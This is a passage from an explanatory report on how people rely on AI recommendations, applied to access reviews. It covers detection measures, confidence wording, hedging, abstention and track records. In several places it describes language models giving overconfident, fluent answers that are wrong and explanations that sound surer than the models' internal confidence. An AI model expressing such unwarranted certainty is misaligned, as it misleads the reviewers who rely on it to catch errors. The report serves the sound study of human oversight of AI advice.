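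Airports routinely do this with threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons or bombs to the images of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that regulators in many countries require it and that airports also use it to identify officers who miss too many threats. They note that some projected images look unrealistic. An officer may spot these because they look fake, which would make the officer's detection rate for real threats look better than it is.

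The result also depends on how obvious the planted errors are. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could spot errors planted in an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. A researcher could therefore make the same experts look more or less careful by changing the size of the errors.

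Another problem with planting only errors in the AI's output is that a person who objects to everything catches them all. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends placing surprising but true statements beside the errors and scoring both. In the paper's test, the language model refused to state falsehoods about the candidate's materials, so the designers used code to insert the errors after the model replied.

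Planted cases can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. When they added 50 displays that all contained a T, the students found more Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. A further experiment with two kinds of target suggested that the benefit was largely limited to targets resembling the planted ones.

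Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result with simulated tumours. They compared having two people examine each image with having one person do it after enough targets were added to raise the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%. With the added targets, people found more of the original targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from those without (d′) stayed about the same.

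Both results suggest that reviewers who see many planted errors become more alert than in ordinary work, so their measured false-alarm rate may be too low. Spreading a few planted cases over many reviews should reduce this problem. An organisation comparing two review screens can also plant the same cases in both, so that any extra alertness affects the two results alike.

### What d′ takes for granted

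The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of correct and incorrect advice vary equally around their averages. If that is false, d′ can change when people merely become more or less strict. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, showed this with 31 professional screeners. When the researchers told them to call more bags suspicious, their d′ fell, though their ability had presumably not changed. So did A′, a common alternative to d′ that involves a similar assumption. A third measure, dₐ, stayed constant:

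dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

A hit means finding a prohibited item, and s is the spread of impressions for harmless bags divided by the spread for dangerous ones. The measure stayed constant with s set at 0.6, possibly because prohibited items range from obvious to well hidden, so impressions of dangerous bags vary more than impressions of harmless ones.

Wrong recommendations may likewise range from absurd to subtle. If we treat them like the dangerous bags and set s at 0.6, dₐ is 0.18 for reviewer A and 1.24 for reviewer B, a much wider gap than between their d′ values. If correct recommendations vary more, by the same ratio, the values are 1.70 and 1.74, and B's apparent advantage almost disappears. To find out which assumption fits, researchers can ask reviewers how confident they are in each decision, then calculate the hit and false-alarm rates at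 several levels of strictness and plot them as a curve. The area under the curve measures discrimination without assuming a particular shape. Sterchi and colleagues advise researchers who lack such a curve to report dₐ alongside d′.

Combining people's answers can also make d′ understate how well each person tells correct advice from incorrect advice. Suppose one reviewer accepts 98% of correct and 84% of incorrect advice, and another accepts 50% and 16%. Each has a d′ of about 1, but their average rates, 74% and 50%, give a d′ of 0.64.

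Pooling can also make discrimination appear where there is none. Imagine that one manager accepts 90% of all recommendations, right or wrong, in a department where 2% are wrong. Another accepts 50%, right or wrong, in a department where 30% are wrong. Neither can tell good advice from bad, but if each handles 100 recommendations, their combined decisions give a d′ of about 0.56 because the more accepting manager got better advice. Researchers should therefore estimate d′ for each person, or use a statistical model that allows for differences between people and cases. Marques Mourato and Boidot (2026), in *Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior*, fitted such models to decisions by sonar analysts looking for mines, partly to learn whether the analysts or the images mattered more.

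### Measuring what better judgement would be worth

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* takes another approach, comparing a person's results with the best anyone could have achieved with the same information. It starts from a contradiction in earlier research. Teams of people and AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow the AI too little. Yet when researchers look for the cause, they often find that people accepted wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much.

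The framework splits the loss into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In an invented example, a reviewer and an AI disagree about 100 accounts. The evidence on the screen divides the accounts into two groups of 50. The AI is right 90% of the time in one group and 30% of the time in the other.

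1. Always following the AI gives 45 + 15 = 60 right decisions. This is the baseline, the best result without looking at individual cases.
2. Following the AI only in the first group gives 45 + 35 = 80. This is the benchmark, so looking at the cases is worth at most 20 decisions.
3. The actual reviewer follows the AI on 40 accounts in the first group and 30 in the second, without discriminating further within either group, and gets 60 right.
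4. Someone who also followed the AI 70 times, but in the best possible cases, would get 72 right.

The reliance loss is (80 − 72) ÷ 20 = 0.4, and the discrimination loss is (72 − 60) ÷ 20 = 0.6. Persuading this reviewer to follow the AI less often could therefore recover at most 8 of the 20 missing decisions unless the reviewer also chose better cases. (In this framework, "over-reliance" means following the AI more often than the best overall rate, rather than accepting a particular piece of wrong advice.)

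*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Nearly all the loss came from failing to tell good advice from bad. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but correcting that alone would have gained them very little. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little by considering their answers, so the experiment was a poor test of teamwork.

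Because the framework works with payoffs, it can account for some errors being worse than others, which d′ alone cannot. But it needs each person's first answer and an estimate of how informative the evidence was. That estimate is hard to make when every case is unique, as with written documents. Treating each document as its own category makes the benchmark unrealistically high, while grouping similar documents may make it too low.

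### A test for new designs

A review screen or procedure meant to curb over-reliance improves discrimination only if it lowers acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of right advice, measured on the z scale rather than in percentage points. Suppose a warning banner leads reviewer A to accept 76% of incorrect recommendations instead of 86%, and 88% of correct ones instead of 98%. Both rates fall by ten points, but d′ drops from 0.97 to 0.47, and the total cost barely changes, from 879 to 874. If a different screen brought the rates to 60% and 96%, d′ would rise to 1.50 and the cost would fall to 638. The most convincing result is a fall in acceptance of wrong advice with no fall for right advice, because that is an improvement whatever one assumes about the spread of impressions or the cost of each mistake.

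## Confident and fluent wording

Software that recommends keeping Phil in the Fresh Skin group could give a 90% probability that he still needs the access. It could say that he "definitely" needs it, or add "I think". It could also leave out any statement of confidence and make the case in three well-written paragraphs. A reviewer may take the number, the "definitely" or the fluent writing as a sign that the recommendation is right, but each is a good sign only under certain conditions.

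When an AI system gives a probability with each recommendation, an organisation can check the probabilities, because about 90% of the recommendations marked 90% should turn out to be correct. If the system uses phrases such as "definitely" or "I think" instead, the reader has to guess the probability. The guess is sound only if the system uses each phrase consistently and the reader understands it the same way.

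Readers tend to infer knowledge from fluency, which covers length, polish and a ready explanation. That can be reasonable with human authors, since people who don't understand a subject usually struggle to explain it at length. But language models can write just as smoothly when they are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that citations, tidy structure and assertive phrasing can lead users to mistake polish for reliability.

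### The confidence rule of thumb

People tend to assume that a confident advisor is well informed. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, called this the confidence heuristic. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisors who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One advisor's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and the other's were too extreme. Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone worked, reported that both advisors were right about the same number of the 24 stocks. Still, most students judged the overconfident advisor more knowledgeable, and two thirds would have preferred to hire that one.

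The rule often works because real advisors who say they are more confident are often more accurate, though sometimes only slightly. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied confidence and accuracy independently to find out what happens when confidence is misleading. Their participants, mostly students, estimated people's weight from photographs of the head and shoulders, then saw a fictional advisor's estimate and could revise their own. Confident advisors were 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. Accurate advisors were right about five photographs in a row, while inaccurate ones missed by two to four ten-pound bands each time.

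In the first experiment, 184 people learned the true weight after each of these photographs. They gave accurate advisors' advice a weighting of 0.84 and inaccurate advisors' advice 0.54, and the advisor's confidence made no reliable difference. But errors hurt the credibility of confident advisors more. Participants rated inaccurate advisors' credibility at 2.23 on average if they had been confident and 2.84 if they had not. For accurate advisors, confidence raised the rating a little (4.00 against 3.67).

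The second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants learned how accurate the advice was. Some learned this after every photograph, some never did, and others could buy the information with one of the lottery tickets they were earning.

| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Weight given to confident advisors | Weight given to unconfident advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (no reliable difference) |
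| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Without feedback, people gave accurate and inaccurate advice almost the same weight (0.77 and 0.79). Confidence also discouraged checking. When people could buy feedback, 53% of those with an unconfident advisor did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one.

In access reviews, complaints reveal when access was wrongly revoked but rarely when it was wrongly approved. Confident wording is therefore likely to keep its influence on approvals, where errors do the most harm.

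In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was very certain. Woo (2025) ran ten experiments for a doctoral thesis, *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, and found that people paid limited attention to whether an adviser's wording suited the kind of uncertainty. But when the available information was clear and the adviser still sounded unsure, people often lost confidence in their own answer, even if the adviser agreed with it. A hedged recommendation might therefore unsettle a manager who was about to approve access out of habit. Measures that count only switches after a disagreement would miss this loss of confidence.

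### What calibration adds

Suppose three systems each recommend approving access 100 times and are each right 80 times. If wrongly accepting a recommendation does 20 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, a reviewer should accept a recommendation unchecked only if it is more than about 95% likely to be right (20 ÷ 21).

| System | Stated confidence | Recommendations that are right | Accepted unchecked | Errors accepted |
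|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% for all 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 96% for 50, 64% for 50 | 48 and 32 | 50 | 2 |
| Z | 99% for all 100 | 80 | 100 | 20 |

Z is overconfident, and a reviewer who believes it accepts every error. X is perfectly calibrated, but it reports 80% confidence in every recommendation, so the reviewer can't tell which ones are likely to be wrong and has to check them all. Y is just as well calibrated, but it reports lower confidence in the recommendations that are more likely to be wrong, so the reviewer can catch 18 of the 20 errors by checking the less confident half.

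Useful confidence therefore has to be both calibrated and informative. A common measure of informativeness is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. X and Z score 0.5, no better than guessing, and Y scores 0.75. If Y's stated confidence levels were 99% and 97% instead, its AUC would still be 0.75, but a reviewer who believed them would accept all 20 errors.

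Someone who sees how often a system is right can correct for misleading confidence scores. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence changed what people believed about its answers, but its observed accuracy more strongly affected whether they accepted those answers.

### Words of certainty from language models

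Language models rarely indicate how certain an answer is unless prompted, and readers seem to take a plain answer as a certain one. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people answering trivia questions chose whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up themselves. They relied on answers that expressed certainty nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones such as "The answer is (A)" just as often. They looked up about 90% of the hedged answers. A bare "approve" beside a name may therefore influence a reviewer as much as "definitely approve".

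Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested both models and people in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They first had GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 answer 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in each of five languages, using phrases that expressed certainty or doubt. A model's overconfidence rate is the share of its strongly worded answers that were wrong.

They then recruited three groups of 45 people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, half in each language. With each question came only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and the person chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Averaged over the four languages, people relied on 65.42% of the strongly worded replies. Multiplying the two rates gives a measure of risk:

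overreliance risk = overconfidence rate × rate of relying on strongly worded answers

| Language | Strongly worded replies relied on | GPT-4o: overconfidence | GPT-4o: risk | Llama 3.1 8B: overconfidence | Llama 3.1 8B: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% | 38.0% | 25.2% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 62.7% | 34.2% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% | 76.8% | 47.5% |
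| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% | 69.6% | 55.0% |

In English, about 7 or 8 of every 100 strongly worded answers from GPT-4o would be wrong and relied on. The larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, fell between the two in the table.

The 65% figure does not by itself show over-reliance. About 85% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were right, so someone could rely on 65% of them without accepting an error. Participants saw only opening words, not answers, so they could not be that selective, and nobody accepted a wrong answer from one of these models. The risk is therefore a projection from the two rates, which come from different questions.

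The Japanese results show that more hedging does not always make people more cautious. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's markers expressed doubt, far more than in English. But people were also more likely to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers routinely hedge.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether a reader could at least learn what a particular model's uncertainty phrases mean. They used 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a statement, they asked it the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the statement. They then averaged the results for all statements containing a given phrase.

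These averages predicted a model's confidence in new statements using the same phrase fairly well within one set of questions, but less well across sets. For GPT-5, the average for a phrase was off by 11 percentage points on the same set and by 26 points on other sets. Most models ranked their phrases fairly consistently, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged statements. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged statements, the correlation between rankings for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

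Readers may learn something from whether a model hedges, but little from whether it says "I think" or "probably". A model's internal confidence also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### What models know and what readers infer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. They calculated internal confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. They asked 301 people to each estimate how likely each of 40 answers was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions, and from the small version of GPT-4o for trivia questions. Newer models have since replaced all three. The researchers chose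 questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were worse at telling them apart, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

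A second experiment, with 179 of the 301 participants, varied the wording and length of the model's responses. Each response expressed its certainty as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and included a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. More certain wording and longer explanations both made readers more confident. The extra text did not help readers spot errors, as their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

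Steyvers and colleagues offer two untested conjectures about why models' explanations sound surer than the models' internal confidence warrants. One is that developers train models on human preferences, and people prefer detailed answers. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, the most likely next text is a justification of it. Microsoft's discontinued Access Review Agent also produced its decision first and its written reasons afterwards. Such reasons can still be useful if the reviewer checks the facts in them. References need checking too, because *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased people's trust even when they gave the answer little support.

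### Does expressed doubt help people reject errors?

Hedged wording can make people accept less advice without making them any better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a reviewer who knows nothing about the cases accepts 90% of plain recommendations and 30% of hedged ones. If the software hedges 20% of its recommendations regardless of whether they are right, the reviewer accepts 78% of both the right and the wrong ones, and d′, which measures how well the reviewer separates the two, is 0. If the software hedges 10% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, the reviewer accepts 84% and 54%, and d′ rises to about 0.9 solely because the software hedges more often when it is wrong.

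Steyvers and colleagues simulated well-placed hedges by keeping only cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers were then better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

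In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people quickly learned when to rely on an AI called Marvin if its confident and hedged wording matched its accuracy. After 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of its confident answers and about 1% of its hedged ones. Only overconfident wording did lasting damage to this skill. People who started with an underconfident Marvin chose well between relying on an answer and looking it up 66% of the time at first, but 98% once its wording became reliable. People with an overconfident Marvin relied on its confident wrong answers 73% of the time and also began to rely on hedged answers they should have looked up.

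Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, found that hedges helped even when placed at random. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and showed most participants answers from a fictional AI search engine, four of which were right. For one group, half the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", whether or not they were right. This group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time and answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.9% and 63.9% in a group that saw no hedges. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that people accepted about 98% of right answers and 52% of wrong ones with hedges, compared with about 95% and 67% without them. The hedges therefore seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which fits the researchers' own exploratory analysis.

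The hedges were placed at random, so they could not show which answers were wrong. They probably helped by leading people to check. Participants could use any source, and they reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. However, people in this group were about equally accurate on hedged and unhedged answers, so the hedges may have made them warier in general. A group with no AI scored 74.2%, so the hedges did little more than undo the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

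Some ways of marking uncertainty in an AI's answer can discourage people from checking it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on small pieces of text, on the whole answer and on the relations within the answer. Marking small pieces made people agree with the AI more. Marking relations made them search the internet less and open fewer sources, apparently because they relied on the markings.

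On this evidence, an AI's expressed doubt helps people tell right answers from wrong ones if it appears mainly with wrong answers or leads people to evidence they can use. Otherwise, it mostly changes how much of the AI's advice they accept.

### When the AI declines to answer

An AI can also withhold a recommendation. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the way people respond when the AI does give advice. They analysed responses from 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. People first answered alone, then saw a message from the AI and gave a final answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the advice in advance.

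One group received advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input seemed useful. In fact, they randomly chose two decisions between the third and sixth on which this group saw "No advice available." Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

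| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, though the fall among the 340 alone was not. Because the self-rated experts made up only a quarter of the sample, the two changes roughly cancelled out overall.

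Abstention seems to have kept the experts from becoming less receptive to advice, rather than making them more receptive. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Experts whose AI sometimes abstained accepted its advice 61% of the time early on and 67% later. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this difference to reduced mental effort, which the experts did report. But the researchers estimate that this raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

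All the advice was correct, so the experiment cannot show whether abstention helps people reject errors. Random abstention could let more errors through by making reviewers more likely to accept those that remain. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer accepts 38% of them whether right or wrong, including 19 errors. If the AI withholds 100 at random and the reviewer then accepts 53% of the rest, about 24 errors get through. If it instead withholds the 100 least certain, and 30 of those are wrong, only about 11 errors get through, although the reviewer must decide the withheld cases alone.

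### From quiz questions to access decisions

None of these experiments involved granting or revoking access. Quiz participants mostly could not know the answers, so the wording was almost their only evidence. A manager who knows that Phil is on loan to the project has better evidence and should depend less on the wording, but one who faces an unfamiliar permission name is much more like the quiz participants.

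Checking is also harder in access work. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet, but a reviewer with 84 decisions may have to ask a colleague or a system owner about each doubtful one. An unsure reviewer may then guess or approve out of habit instead of checking.

Errors were also far more common in several of these experiments than they may be in access recommendations. Kim and colleagues' AI was wrong half the time. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the software hedges 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, as in the earlier example. It would hedge 30 wrong recommendations and 95 right ones, so about three quarters of its hedges would be false alarms, and reviewers could learn to ignore them. Another 20 wrong recommendations would have no hedge.

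## Expertise, track record and agreement between sources

A reviewer can judge a recommendation by its source as well as by its content and wording. The source may have a reputation for accuracy or a good record from last quarter, and a second tool may agree with it. These cues can help the reviewer decide how much to rely on the source in general. But if a cue is the same for all of a source's recommendations, the reviewer cannot use it to tell which ones are wrong.

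### Labels of expertise and stated accuracy

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of research in which people relied more on a message when they believed its source was credible. People also rely more on a computer system when researchers tell them it is more accurate.

If a vendor states that its software is 95% accurate, reviewers may accept more of its recommendations, but they still don't know which ones to doubt. Separate accuracy figures for different groups of users would help more. If the software is right 99% of the time about people who signed in this week but only 70% of the time about people on long leave, reviewers know to check the recommendations about people on leave.

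### The reviewer's own expertise

Experts tend to discount good AI advice. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by incorrect advice. They also cite evidence that professional forecasters favour algorithms less than laypeople do, which makes the forecasters less accurate.

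People's belief in their own expertise may affect how they weigh AI advice more than their actual skill does. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment on financial decisions, when the AI always gave advice, people who rated themselves as experts accepted only about half as much of its sound advice as others did, though some of these rejections did no harm because the person's first answer was just as good. When the AI sometimes withheld advice, self-rated skill also predicted how people responded, but the accuracy of their first answers did not. By analogy, a long-serving system owner might dismiss a correct recommendation to revoke access, while a new manager might follow a mistaken recommendation to approve it.

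A new manager could avoid that mistake by saying they don't know, but AI advice seems to discourage this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people almost always answered once they had access to AI advice, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with AI answered more questions than those without it but gave fewer correct answers, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Microsoft's access reviews include a "Don't know" button, and reviewers might use it less if they see a recommendation beside each name.

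### Four experiments on an assistant's track record

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to rely less on an AI assistant that keeps making mistakes. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, by choosing between two answers and rating their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false.

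The first four conversations established the assistant's track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of them. It supported the person's own answer in two of these conversations and opposed it in the other two. In the fifth, it opposed every person's answer. People in the feedback groups learned the correct answer after each conversation.

The table shows how many people adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation, according to its record in the first four.

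| Experiment | Feedback | Question in the fifth conversation | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | One the person was unsure about; assistant right for about half of people | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | As in experiment 1 | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students, including those given only hints) | Yes | The person's most confident correct answer; assistant always wrong | 67% | – | 21% |
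| 3 | No | As above | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (263 adults, including those with human advisors) | Yes | One the person was confident about; assistant right for about half of people | 90% | 55% | – |

The third experiment is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive it or not. A good record made the assistant much more persuasive when people received feedback. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as the one that had always been right (48% versus 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant).

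The 67% is a measure of over-reliance, because these people had been about 95% sure of a correct answer and gave it up for a wrong one after seeing the assistant be right four times. They had learned from feedback to trust the assistant, which made them more likely to accept its first mistake. Without feedback, the figure was 38%. Access software that is usually right could create the same problem, because people who have learned to trust it will more easily accept its rare errors.

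Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants mostly starts high, and that people lose it when they learn of errors. In the fourth experiment, the language model persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation, before it had any track record.

Some people in the third experiment received only a one-line hint, such as "The correct answer is: A", instead of a conversation. In the fifth round, hints persuaded 17% of people and conversations persuaded 42%. Among people given feedback, hints persuaded 25% when the source had always been right and 6% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. A bare "approve" beside a name is more like a hint than a conversation, so the conversation figures may overstate its influence. But people who saw hints also failed to learn from the source's record unless they received feedback.

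The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants. Over all five conversations, 83% of people ended up with the answer GPT-5 argued for, and 65% with the one a human argued for. These figures include conversations in which the advisor supported what the person already thought, and everyone received feedback. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed, and 90% of people ended up with GPT-5's answer when it had a perfect record, compared with 55% when its record was mixed. A perfect record made little difference for human advisors (51% compared with 45%). The human advisors were not experts, often had to defend an answer they had not chosen, and wrote much shorter messages than GPT-5, so the experiment does not show that people would prefer an AI's advice to a knowledgeable colleague's.

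People distinguished between good and bad advisors more in their ratings than in their behaviour. In the first experiment, 61% of people followed the assistant that had always been wrong, although participants then rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7. In the second, people recognised that the always-right assistant had made fewer errors than the others but were no more likely to follow it.

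People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability got more of the initial questions right, but they were no harder to persuade, unlike the self-rated financial experts. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, as were those who were confident of a correct answer. From all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that language models would persuade about 82% of people who were 50% sure of a correct answer and 60% of those who were 90% sure. For people just as sure of a wrong answer, the estimates were 83% and 77%. Confidence therefore helped people tell good advice from bad, but it was unreliable, as 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

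The experiments have limits. Each person had only five short conversations in one sitting, with no reward for accuracy, and the assistant's errors were deliberate. Months of using a tool at work might teach people more.

### When people learn without feedback

Earlier studies found that people can learn how good an advisor is without anyone telling them the right answers. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, showed 46 people two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and asked which held more. On each trial, one of four virtual advisors then gave an opinion, and people could revise their answers. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Even participants who received no feedback on individual answers moved further towards the more accurate advisors' opinions.

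They could do this because accurate advisors agreed with them more often. If two people's errors are independent, then:

agreement rate = (judge's accuracy × advisor's accuracy) + (judge's error rate × advisor's error rate)

The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time. An advisor who was right 80% of the time would therefore agree with them on about 63% of trials, and one who was right 60% of the time on about 54%. People can compare advisors more accurately by giving more weight to agreement on answers they feel sure about. But a nine-point difference is too small to detect reliably in a handful of trials, and participants met each advisor about 100 times.

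People cannot judge advisors by agreement if they are only guessing themselves. Someone who is right half the time will agree with every advisor half the time, however good the advisor is. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, participants got only 49% of the initial questions right, and the design ensured that every assistant agreed with them in exactly two of the first four conversations. Jones and colleagues suggest this may be why participants did not learn.

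In a 2000 study, Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people when historical events had happened. Each advisor gave a year and a range, so people could recognise a poor advisor from an absurd date or a range of several centuries. A choice between two answers provides much less evidence of an advisor's quality, and a language model can make a poor answer sound reasonable.

Agreement between a person and an advisor is misleading if both make the same mistakes. In Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, one advisor was right 80% of the time but agreed with participants only 60% of the time, while another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time. Without feedback, participants' stated trust followed agreement, not accuracy. Both agreement and accuracy affected how they revised their answers, but agreement had the larger effect. Even participants who received feedback favoured the advisors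 who agreed with them more often.

### Feedback in access reviews

Jones and colleagues did not study access reviews, so the similarity between reviewers and the groups without feedback is an inference. The similarity is strongest for recommendations to approve, because wrong approvals rarely draw complaints.

People complain when their access is wrongly revoked, which can give a manager a lopsided view of the software. Suppose a manager accepts 80 recommendations to approve, of which four are wrong, and four recommendations to deny, of which one is wrong. The manager hears only about the wrong denial, because it is the only error that draws a complaint. To the manager, the software seems to have been right about every approval and wrong about a quarter of the denials. If trust starts high and falls only when people learn of errors, the manager will keep trusting the approvals and begin to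 doubt the denials.

Agreement is unlikely to correct this impression. Suppose a manager approves 94% of permissions and the software recommends approving 90%. Even if both sets of decisions were random, they would match about 85% of the time. A manager who takes agreement as a sign of quality would then trust software whose recommendations are unrelated to who needs access. If both relied on the date of the last sign-in, they would agree even more often.

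Managers who know their staff's work may learn about an AI's reliability without feedback by recognising absurd recommendations, much as people can recognise an absurd date.

### When two parts of one system agree

A reviewer may also see two automated assessments of the same case and take their agreement as evidence that they are right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 non-professionals who had experience buying or assessing used cars. Each person judged whether the asking price in each of 16 listings was reasonable or too high. Participants saw the AI's advice from the start, as in many access reviews.

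The researchers asked GPT-5.1 to assess each price three times, once from the photographs, once from the written specifications, and once from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the listings so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate ones agreed, so agreement did not make the advice any more likely to be correct.

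| Listings | Separate verdicts | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ from these averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree | Hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% | 0.23 |
| Verdicts agree | Shown | 80.0% | 75.0% | 0.17 |
| Verdicts disagree | Hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% | 0.40 |
| Verdicts disagree | Shown | 69.4% | 53.3% | 0.42 |

When people saw that the two verdicts agreed, they accepted more advice, both right and wrong, while seeing them disagree had almost no effect. People were poor at telling right advice from wrong in every condition, and the extra information did not help. Accepting more advice still led to slightly more correct decisions in this experiment, because the AI was right more often than the participants. The same shift would be harmful if accepting wrong advice did much more damage than rejecting right advice, as with approvals of unneeded access.

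The experiment also tested written explanations, which half the participants saw. Explanations increased acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice also rose, from 60.0% to 62.3%, but this change was not statistically significant. People who saw explanations made slightly more correct decisions overall, but the effect on acceptance did not differ reliably between correct and wrong advice, so there is no good evidence that explanations helped people recognise errors.

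Participants who knew more about cars overrode wrong advice more often. That could reflect better judgement or, as with the financial experts, a general reluctance to accept advice.

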